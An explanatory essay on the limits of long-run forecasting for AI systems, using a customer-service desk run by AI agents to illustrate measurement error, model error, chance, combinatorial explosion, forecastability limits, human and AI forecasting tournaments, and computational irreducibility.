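# Why the long-run effects of AI systems and their environments are hard to predict

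## What a long-run forecast needs, and four ways it can fail

A long-run forecast of an AI system estimates what the system and its surroundings will be doing months or years from now. Firms need these forecasts when they hand work to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), and legislators need them when they write rules that should still make sense in ten years. The forecasts are often wrong, mostly for reasons that long predate AI. Events can unfold in more ways than anyone can work through. The forecaster's rules for predicting the future from the present may be incomplete. Chance events can change the outcome. The forecaster may also have measured the starting point badly.

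These problems are easiest to see by comparison with a forecaster who has none of them. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could analyse all of that data. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". He thought astronomers had come closest to it, and gave the example of a comet whose return they had predicted. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and, after what Laplace called "immense calculations", put its closest approach to the Sun at about the beginning of April 1759. The comet made that approach in mid-March, near enough for Laplace to count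 the forecast as confirmed.

Philosophers now call Laplace's intelligence his demon. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) divide its powers into three. They write a forecast as $y = f_t(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state, $f_t$ is the true rule for how that state changes over a time $t$, and $y$ is the resulting state. The demon knows $x_0$ exactly (observational omniscience), knows $f_t$ exactly (dynamical omniscience), and can calculate $y$ for any starting state and any later time, arbitrarily fast (computational omniscience).

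Three of the four problems each take away one of these powers. Measurement error is the gap between the true state and the recorded state, and it leaves the forecaster without $x_0$. Model error is the part of a forecast's error that comes from imperfect rules, and it leaves the forecaster without $f_t$. Combinatorial explosion is the growth in the number of possible courses of events as choices, agents or steps multiply, and it leaves a forecaster who has both $x_0$ and $f_t$ unable to finish the calculation.

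Randomness causes a different kind of failure. The scheme depends on the state and laws together fixing a single outcome, which they don't do in a world with real chance. Frigg and colleagues say in a footnote that the demon would give perfect probabilities in such a world. It would know the exact odds of every outcome, but not which one would happen.

Laplace would have objected, since he held that chance is only a name for causes we don't know. He thought a molecule of air follows a path as strictly regulated as a planet's. A forecaster can leave open whether every event has a cause, and call an event random if the available information does not determine it.

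### A customer-service desk with ten agents

Suppose a firm hands its customer-service desk to ten AI agents, and its manager wants to know how many complaints a week the firm will get after 4 weeks, 1 year and 10 years. Worry about such complaints is fairly common. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) describes rising frustration in China with AI that answers product questions and handles after-sales problems.

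The *system* here is the ten agents, with their instructions and tools. The *environment* is everything else that affects them or that they affect: customers, other firms' AI agents, competitors, the manager, and consumer law. The *state* is a full description of the system and environment at one moment, such as nine o'clock on the Monday of the handover, including the open cases and the stock in the warehouse. The *rules* are whatever the manager uses to predict a later state from that one. A fitted statistical model counts as a rule, and so does a hunch that complaints will halve once the agents have settled in.

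A forecast also needs a *baseline* to improve on, which is the forecast one would make from long-run frequencies alone, without information about the present case. For the desk, that might be the average weekly complaints at firms of the same size. The *horizon* is how far ahead the forecast reaches (here 4 weeks, 1 year or 10 years), but the word can also mean the point beyond which a forecast does no better than the baseline. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure close to the second sense, the average time for which forecasts stay above some required accuracy. If farmers need weather forecasts that are 80% accurate, and forecasters can achieve that only ten days ahead, then a monthly forecast is of no use to farmers, however much anyone spends on it.

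The desk has all four problems. Suppose one agent grants a refund that another would have refused. The customer posts about it, and other customers ask for the same, which changes the following week's queue. Every conversation can branch like this, and the branches multiply across ten agents and the weeks that follow. Even with a perfect simulator of each agent, the manager could not simulate every possible course of events.

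Suppose complaints fell steadily during a trial, and the manager predicts future complaints by extending the trend. That rule leaves out what customers will do once they learn which phrases get them a refund. Incomplete rules are a particular problem with AI because nobody has a design document from which the agents' behaviour can be derived. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that developers fit a model's free variables to data and so have no complete "first-principles blueprint" of how it works. It adds that watching a model's outputs in a laboratory is unlikely to make developers certain of how it will behave elsewhere.

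In week 30, a chance fire in the warehouse delays several thousand parcels. The manager could not have predicted it from any information available on the day of the handover.

The firm's data had measurement error from the start. The firm counts complaints by a tag that the agents attach to conversations, so it misses customers who give up and shop elsewhere. Forecasts of AI as a whole have the same problem on a larger scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, found only seven systems for which it could link data on resources to data on capability. It also found that a new version of a benchmark (a standard test) can change the scale of earlier scores.

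### Splitting the error into terms

Once the manager's forecast has missed, it would help to know how much of the miss came from where. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, offer a way to divide it up. They work on predicting people's lives from social data, and they first circulated the idea in 2024. Write $y_{\text{true}}$ for the outcome that really occurs and $x_{\text{true}}$ for a perfectly chosen and perfectly measured set of inputs, including the ones nobody has thought to record. Some true relationship $f^*$ links them, up to a leftover $\varepsilon$ that no input accounts for. The forecaster has only the recorded inputs $x_{\text{obs}}$, the recorded outcomes $y_{\text{obs}}$ and a fitted model $f$. If $f(a \mid b)$ stands for the prediction of a model that somebody fitted to outcomes $b$ and then fed with inputs $a$, then

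$$
\begin{aligned}
y_{\text{true}} = {} & f(x_{\text{obs}} \mid y_{\text{obs}}) \\
& + [\,f^*(x_{\text{true}}) - f(x_{\text{true}} \mid y_{\text{true}})\,] \\
& + [\,f(x_{\text{true}} \mid y_{\text{true}}) - f(x_{\text{true}} \mid y_{\text{obs}})\,] \\
& + [\,f(x_{\text{true}} \mid y_{\text{obs}}) - f(x_{\text{obs}} \mid y_{\text{obs}})\,] \\
& + \varepsilon .
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the forecast. The model approximation term below it is the error the fitted model would still have if all the data were perfect, such as the error a manager makes by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The next term is the effect of measuring the outcome badly. For example, a model fitted to tagged complaints predicts the number of tags, which is lower than the number of complaints customers really have. The last bracket is the effect of measuring the inputs badly or leaving some out,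 and $\varepsilon$ is chance.

The brackets cancel in a chain, so the equation is true by construction. It is still useful, because the terms carry signs. Take some invented figures on an arbitrary scale. The true relationship gives 100, the model with perfect data gives 96, the same model fitted to recorded outcomes gives 80, and with the recorded inputs as well it gives 88. The outcome is 103. The forecast of 88 has missed by 15, which splits into 4 for model approximation, 16 for the outcome measure, −8 for the inputs and 3 for chance. The faulty inputs were hiding part of the damage. If the firm cleaned up its inputs and touched nothing else, its forecast would fall to 80 and the miss would grow to 23. (The sizes also depend somewhat on the order in which one swaps the perfect data for the real data, so they are not quite facts about the world.)

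Yan and Rahal explicitly assume no distributional shift, meaning that the true relationship and the amount of chance are the same in the forecast period as in the period the data came from. They grant that this may fail in practice. The manager can probably rely on the assumption over 4 weeks, but it is unrealistic over 10 years. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes the kind of change that breaks it. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back. For a firm with Californian customers, the link between what its agents do and how many people complain may change suddenly.

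More records from before the change won't fix the forecast. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) makes this point about machine learning in physics by listing "domain shift" separately from the errors that a larger sample would reduce.

Economists have long faced such shifts. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon give four reasons a forecaster may miss a quantity that is predictable in principle. The forecaster has only an estimate of the true relationship, the latest data may be missing or wrong, an extreme chance event may occur, and the distribution may shift at an unexpected time. Apart from the shift, this list is close to Yan and Rahal's.

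Hendry and Mizon also explain how a shift can eventually be told apart from bad luck. Complaints return to their old average after a freak week but settle around a new one after a shift. Chebyshev's inequality implies that the chance of a week ten or more standard deviations from the average is at most 1 in 100 for any distribution with finite variance. If the weeks are independent, the chance of two such weeks in a row is at most 1 in 10,000, so a manager who sees two should suspect that the average has moved.

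The decomposition also has no term for computation. Yan and Rahal write $f(x)$ as if its value can always be computed. This is true for most statistical models, but it may not be for ten agents and their customers over a year. A forecaster who has the right rule but can't run it may take a shortcut. The resulting error could be classed as model approximation, but it needs a different remedy because better data and theory wouldn't help.

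*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear, extreme example of this. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. Anyone with the key can reproduce every digit. If the generator is as strong as cryptographers believe such programs can be, then without the key no feasible calculation predicts the next digit noticeably better than guessing does. An observer who has ordinary computing power but not the key therefore has to treat the digits as random, even though the key determines all of them.

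The same work gives a more hopeful example for forecasters with limited resources. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer who can't simulate the whole grid can still learn which shapes recur and how they move. The manager may likewise be able to forecast a weekly total without following any individual conversation.

Both omissions can be added to Yan and Rahal's sum as extra terms. The term for computation is the difference between $f(x_{\text{obs}} \mid y_{\text{obs}})$ and the number the manager actually computed. The term for changing rules is $f^*_{\text{later}}(x_{\text{true}}) - f^*_{\text{now}}(x_{\text{true}})$, which is how much the true relationship will have changed by the date the forecast is for. Over ten years, this second term could easily be the largest in the sum, and the manager's present data may contain almost no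 information about it.

### Reducible error, and unpredictable from what

Error is reducible if more knowledge could remove it, and irreducible if it would remain even with perfect rules and perfect measurement. Statisticians often call these "epistemic" and "aleatoric" error. In Yan and Rahal's sum, the three bracketed terms are reducible and $\varepsilon$ is not. Error from computation is also reducible, though sometimes only with more computing power than anyone will ever have.

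The dividing line depends on the forecaster's model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is predictable given enough microscopic detail and random only for a model that leaves the detail out. Radioactive decay is different because, in standard quantum mechanics, no extra detail would make it predictable. Most of what happens to a customer-service desk is surely like the die roll. For example, an electrician who had seen the wiring in that warehouse might have given quite different odds on a fire.

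So the word "unpredictable" needs a complement: unpredictable from what? Hendry and Mizon build this into their definition. Let the information set $I_{t-1}$ be everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast. A quantity $y_t$ is unpredictable with respect to that set if

$$D(y_t \mid I_{t-1}) = D(y_t),$$

that is, if the probabilities of its possible values are the same with the information as without it. The right-hand side is the baseline, and nobody can beat it with that information. Add one item to the set and the equality may fail. A courier strike in week 12 may be unpredictable from the firm's files and perfectly predictable from the union's. Yan and Rahal press the same point on social scientists who call life outcomes hard to predict: hard, they reply, from what researchers can currently measure. It isn't a new thought. Laplace had already written that probability is relative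 partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge.

Calling an error reducible also doesn't specify what kind of knowledge would reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data may not reduce it, though textbooks tend to say it will. For example, a forecaster might have records only from setting A, where every outcome is a fresh, fair coin flip, but need to forecast setting B, where every outcome matches a hidden coin that has already landed. The flips in A are unrelated to the hidden coin, so a million more records from A would leave the odds at 50:50. A single observation from B would reveal how the hidden coin landed.

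Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. This division applies fairly well to the desk. Suppose the manager doesn't know how the agents will treat customers when the payment system goes down, and can't tell from their behavior in ordinary weeks. If such outages affect one conversation in 10,000, Young's result implies that the firm's logs will be almost useless on this question until they contain roughly 10,000 conversations. The manager would learn more, and sooner, by staging an outage on a quiet afternoon.

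## Choosing what to forecast and how far ahead

The manager asked for a forecast of weekly complaints, but could have asked whether the next customer will complain, what share of customers will complain over a year, or whether firms will still have customer-service desks in 2036. These questions concern the same agents and customers, but some are far easier to answer than others. The choice of what to forecast, and in how much detail, often matters more than the choice of method.

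### Fine detail and broad averages

A jar of air is the standard example of a system that is easier to predict as a whole than in detail. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule for long, since it collides with others billions of times a second. But the pressure follows from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas through the ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$. Physicists use the term coarse-graining for replacing a detailed description with a few totals or averages in this way. Stephen Wolfram popularized the idea that for some systems the only way to learn the outcome is to simulate every step. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, uses the jar of air to argue that this depends on the level of description.

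The pressure is steady because the molecules' departures from the average cancel out. If $N$ molecules move more or less independently, chance fluctuations in their average are about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A litre of room air holds about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, so the fluctuations are less than one part in a hundred billion.

Weather and climate differ in a similar way. Detailed weather forecasts lose their value after about two weeks, so meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next July, though they can say that the month will probably be warmer there than next January. Climate is the statistics of weather over many years, and it depends much less on today's weather than on sunlight, oceans and greenhouse gases. A climate projection for 2080 therefore needs an assumption about how much carbon dioxide people will emit.

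We can also make forecasts about an AI agent at different scales. Its next word is hard to predict because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word and then usually draws one at random. Its success rate over 10,000 tasks is much easier to predict, provided the tasks resemble earlier ones. Its effect on a whole industry can be harder to predict than its success rate, because that effect isn't an average over many independent cases. There is only one customer-service industry, for example, and what AI does to it may depend on a few laws, prices and company decisions.

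Even the success rate is less safe than it looks. Suppose the desk handles 10,000 conversations a week and each has a 2% chance of ending in a complaint. The manager should expect 200 complaints. If the conversations are independent, the standard deviation is only 14. But the ten agents may well run on the same underlying model, so that one bad update makes all of them worse at once. If $p$ is the chance of a complaint, $N$ the number of conversations and $\rho$ the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the complaint rate is

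$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[\,1+(N-1)\rho\,\bigr].$$

If $\rho$ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 14 complaints to about 141. Adding more conversations would barely reduce the variation in the complaint rate, because the part that conversations share doesn't average out.

Coarse-graining also discards detail that somebody may need. A manager deciding how many people to roster next Monday gets no help from a reliable ten-year average. A reasonable compromise is to forecast less detail at longer horizons: the weekly count of complaints at 4 weeks, perhaps a quarterly average at 1 year, and at 10 years only whether complaints will be above or below today's level.

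### The largest possible gain over the baseline

Forecasters would benefit from knowing, before they build a model, the maximum possible improvement over the baseline at each horizon. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) sets out a measure of this. The climate scientist Timothy DelSole published the measure's central identity in 2004, and Catt works out what it implies for forecasting in general.

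The measure uses log loss, a way of scoring forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability $q$ to what then happened gets a penalty of $-\log q$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The penalty is 0 for someone who was certain and right, 0.69 for someone who gave the outcome 50%, and 4.6 for someone who gave it 1%.

Let $Y_{t+h}$ be the quantity $h$ steps ahead and $I_t$ the information set at the time of the forecast. The baseline's average penalty is the entropy $H(Y_{t+h})$. The best possible forecast gives the true probabilities conditional on $I_t$, and its average penalty is the conditional entropy $H(Y_{t+h} \mid I_t)$. Forecastability is the difference,

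$$F(h) = H(Y_{t+h}) - H(Y_{t+h} \mid I_t),$$

which is also called the mutual information between the future value and what the forecaster knows. When it is zero, the quantity is unpredictable in exactly the sense that Hendry and Mizon gave the word.

A real forecaster, with probabilities $q_h$ instead of the true $p_h^{*}$, has an average penalty of

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q_h] = H(Y_{t+h} \mid I_t) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_h^{*} \,\|\, q_h)\bigr].$$

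The last term is the approximation part. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecaster's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Catt calls the other term the irreducible part.

In an invented example, the desk gets more than 200 complaints in half of all weeks. The marketing calendar shows a promotion in half the weeks, and the chance of more than 200 complaints is 90% in those weeks and 10% in the others. The baseline penalty is 0.693 and the best possible is 0.325, so the forecastability is 0.368 nats. A cautious manager who forecasts 70% and 30% gets an average penalty of 0.441. This captures 0.252 of the available 0.368 nats, or about 68%, and the remaining 0.116 is approximation error.

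No method can gain more than 0.368 from that calendar. A larger model or a faster computer can reduce the approximation part, at best to zero, but its output still depends only on the information it received. Processing that information can lose some of its predictive value but can't add any. Catt calls this "complexity futility". To do better, the manager needs another source of information, such as the delivery company's strike notices.

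The limit holds only for a fixed information set, which is easy to overlook when applying this result to AI. A manager who replaces a small statistical model with a large language model will often get better forecasts, partly because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about customers, strikes and consumer law. That text enlarges the information set, so the improvement doesn't break the limit. Catt uses "irreducible" to mean irreducible *given this information set*, so the term includes errors that better measurement would remove.

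Forecastability need not fall steadily with the horizon. Catt works through two kinds of series, and in the simpler one each value is a fraction $\phi$ of the last one plus fresh noise, which gives

$$F(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl(1-\phi^{2h}\bigr).$$

With $\phi = 0.3$, forecastability is 0.047 nats one step ahead and about 0.004 at two steps, so there is almost nothing to gain after the first. With $\phi = 0.95$ it starts at 1.16 and has fallen to about 0.22 by the tenth step. (Catt's text puts this second series above 0.5 nats through step ten, but the formula doesn't give that.)

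The other series is monthly and has a yearly cycle. For a forecaster who knows only the current month's value, forecastability is 0.14 nats one month ahead, almost zero at six months, and about 0.5 nats at twelve. A complaints series with a Christmas peak might behave like this. Someone who found that forecasts were no better than the baseline at six months, and stopped testing there, would miss the recovery at twelve. So there isn't always a single horizon beyond which forecasts stop being useful. The useful horizons also depend on the baseline, since one that already allowed for the time of year would leave less to gain at twelve months.

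Forecasters estimate $F(h)$ from past data, which limits its use over long horizons. Catt recommends at least 200 observations and no more than three past values as inputs. For weekly complaints, that means almost four years of records, and the underlying relationships must not have changed during that time. In companion work on more than 42,000 series, Catt found that series with higher estimated forecastability tended to have lower forecast error at five of six sampling frequencies. This is decent evidence that the estimate is useful for series with long, stable histories. The manager can't use it to learn how forecastable complaints are ten years ahead, because the agents have no history of that length.

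### Writing the question down

Using the measure requires first specifying $Y$. For AI systems this takes some work, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a framework for it. The framework describes a prediction problem by its task instances, the AI systems that handle them, the users, the horizon, and the outcome of interest (termed "validity", which covers correctness, safety and much else).

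Forecasts range from the very small to the fairly large. A content filter has to predict whether one model will give an unsafe answer to one prompt, with a time horizon of practically zero. A software firm wants to know how many hours an AI assistant will save its programmers over six months. Researchers may want to know how dependent a person will become on a chatbot after long use. That forecast requires the whole sequence of the person's requests.

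In this framework, unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any predictor can achieve within a given budget of data, memory or computing power. The budget is a useful addition because Catt's limit assumes a forecaster who can calculate anything.

The framework also separates how good a system is from how predictable it is. In one example, six self-driving systems all score 62.5% on average. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger who checks the map or the weather knows when to take the wheel. These two are more useful than two of the others, whose failures are hard to predict from either condition. But predictability alone is a poor goal, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

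For the desk, the instances are customers' cases, the systems are the ten agents, the users are the customers, and the outcome is the number of complaints in a week. In a 4-week forecast, all of these terms refer to things that exist. In 10 years, the firm will almost certainly have replaced the agents, perhaps several times, and many of the customers will be different people or other firms' software. The manager therefore has to forecast how a system that hasn't been built yet will serve users the firm doesn't yet know. The outcome may also no longer be measured in the same way, because a firm that changes its software may change how it records complaints.

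Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found it hard to learn much from them. Some were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast, for example, had "reliable weather forecasts" coming into use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but later researchers found no figures for exactly that year. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with.

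### How forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years have turned out

One study avoids most of these faults. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts of world politics in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the scores.

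Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of 21 candidates (nearly all of them countries) would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose nuclear status and borders because both change slowly. They chose countries where change was conceivable, because predicting that Iceland won't build a bomb takes no expertise. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as specialists in borders. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

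Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, they calculated the score of a hypothetical forecaster who used the true overall frequency of change as the probability for every country. This baseline was demanding because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

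| Subject | Years ahead | Share that changed | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

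Errors grew with time for everybody, and faster for borders. The gain over the baseline followed a less regular course. For nuclear weapons the specialists gained nothing at five years, when almost nothing had happened, but their error was roughly two-thirds below the baseline at ten years and half below it at 25. For borders, both groups' error was about a third below the baseline at five and ten years and only about a tenth below it at 25. (These shares are rough, since the published scores have two decimals.)

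The nuclear specialists' expertise seems to have helped their forecasts. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. One participant wrote in 1997, "I worry about South Asia and North Korea", and the pattern of forecasts suggests that other specialists shared the worry. Specialists gave 37% to the border changes that occurred and non-specialists gave 41%, so expertise brought no advantage there.

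This evidence is fairly weak, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. The samples were small, the researchers chose questions to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be calm. Their test of the nuclear specialists' lead treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases, yet every positive result comes from India, Pakistan or North Korea. The study refutes the claim that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show that many subjects are like nuclear proliferation. The effects of AI agents seem, if anything, more like the border questions, because the causes are less well understood and there is no short list of likely candidates.

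Longer horizons also bring in events that a forecaster could ignore over shorter ones. If an event has a chance $f$ of happening each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in $T$ years is $1-(1-f)^T$. For example, if there is a 5% chance each year that the supplier of the desk's AI model withdraws it, the chance of withdrawal is about 0.4% over 4 weeks and 40% over 10 years. By this rule, most of Tetlock's forecasters who began with a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too little for the later dates.

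### Forecasts about AI

The scored forecasts about AI cover only about three years. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war. Others were superforecasters, Tetlock's term for people with outstanding records on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

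According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI. Language models did better than most participants expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. Averaged over all four outcomes, superforecasters gave 9.7% and specialists 24.6%.

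Forecasters were too cautious about some technologies and too optimistic about others. They expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram (the superforecasters' median) or $3.50 (the specialists') in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, on which simple rules do well. AI, though, has continued to surprise forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics,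 that year. He counts this among their underestimates.

### AI systems as forecasters

The manager might hand the forecasting to an AI too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate how likely they are. On the market and website questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

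The best specialised AI forecasts almost as well as the typical superforecaster. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives their scores as 68.8 and 68.9, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfection scores 100. Ordinary people average 62.8. Harford points out that both the AI and the superforecaster are closer to guessing than to a perfect score.

The main objection is that the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters and the latest AI systems have answered no questions in common, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was, and it says that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises more specific objections, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. It says that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and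 rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. It also notes that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, produced forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI that copies a good market will score well, but it can't do this for questions that have no market, such as how many complaints a firm will receive.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and in mid-October Harford reported that it was still gathering the forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus has been running a live contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In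 the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. Given these results and those from ForecastBench, it is hard to argue that the best AI forecasters are clearly behind the best people on questions of this kind.

A manager deciding whether to keep the agents at the desk needs to answer conditional questions about how many complaints the firm would get with them and how many without. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people Alexander spoke to expected steady improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

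The time horizon is the larger difficulty. ForecastBench can give a new system a preliminary score about ten days after it enters, once 225 of its data questions have resolved, and places it on the main leaderboard after 50 days. Most things change little over a few weeks, so a forecaster can do well by finding the latest figures and working out how much they usually move. To forecast ten years ahead, the forecaster has to judge which of today's patterns will last, and no one can score a 2026 system's ten-year forecast until 2036.

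Short-run scores also don't help identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future as much as the others did. In Tetlock's 1997 group, the nuclear specialists put the odds of a nuclear war within 10 years at 5% and the non-specialists put them at 13%, so the specialists scored better when no war came. For the next 100 years, the two groups' averages were 40% and 42%, so their records gave no reason to prefer either number.

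## Estimating how many courses events could take

The number of courses events could take grows much faster than the length of the forecast. If there are $b$ choices at each of $d$ steps, there are $b^d$ possible courses, so doubling the number of steps squares the number of courses. An agent that picks one of 5 replies at every turn has about 9.8 million possible sequences of replies in a ten-turn conversation and about 95 trillion in a twenty-turn one.

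Suppose each of the ten agents at the customer-service desk has 100 tools, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and uses one tool per step for 50 steps. A single agent could then take $100^{50} = 10^{100}$ different courses, and the ten together could take $10^{1000}$. A computer that had checked a billion billion courses every second since the Big Bang would have checked about $4 \times 10^{35}$ by now.

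The figure of $10^{1000}$ does not account for the order in which the agents act. That order matters if two of them promise the last item in the warehouse to different customers. Ten sequences of 50 steps can be interleaved in $500!/(50!)^{10}$ ways, or about $10^{489}$, and each combination of sequences can be ordered in that many ways.

The number of possible interactions also depends on how many agents there are. Among $n$ agents there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and about $2^n$ groups. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, so a tester could try them all. With a hundred agents, a tester could still try all 4,950 pairs, but not all of the roughly $10^{30}$ groups.

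Customers' messages add more possibilities. A vocabulary of $V$ words allows $V^L$ messages of $L$ words, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ messages of 20 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a customer could type any of them.

These counts treat every course alike, although most are extremely unlikely. Suppose an agent uses the obvious tool 95% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other 99. The entropy of that choice is about 0.43 nats, the same as for an even choice among $e^{0.43} \approx 1.5$ options. If the steps are independent, one agent taking 50 steps has about 2 billion typical courses instead of $10^{100}$. For ten agents, the number falls from $10^{1000}$ to about $10^{93}$, which is still far too many to simulate.

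### What a large count does and doesn't prove

Someone who calls a system too complex to predict may mean that it has too many cases to list, that nobody can learn the outcome faster than by running it, or that no general method can determine the outcome. People often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence, and none of them shows that a particular AI system is unpredictable.

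A large number of possible cases only rules out checking them one by one. For example, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ ways to choose two 64-bit numbers, but a computer can add any pair because the rule for carrying digits covers every case.

The claim that there is no shortcut comes from Wolfram, who called this property computational irreducibility. His best-known examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. In Rule 90, a cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Working out a single cell 1,024 steps ahead by applying the rule at each step takes 524,800 comparisons. But one comparison is enough, because the cell will be on if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was on at the start. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 110, which looks just as simple. Given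 the right starting row, Rule 110 can run any computer program, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for every program.

For most real systems, irreducibility is a conjecture, based on nobody having found a shortcut. Even where it holds, a forecaster who knows the rules and the starting state can simulate the system, and a fast enough computer may finish before the real system does. The forecaster may also not need to predict the full outcome, as in Sornette's example of the jar of air. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reports in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some irreducible processes become predictable, and even reducible, when described more coarsely.

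The claim that no general method exists is a theorem, and its simplest case is the halting problem. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly predict whether it would ever stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, but stops otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

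Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs do, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no general method can determine whether a program will ever issue a refund. To find out whether a program $P$ stops, one could write a new program that runs $P$ with its outputs switched off and then issues a refund. The new program issues a refund if and only if $P$ stops, so a reliable refund checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

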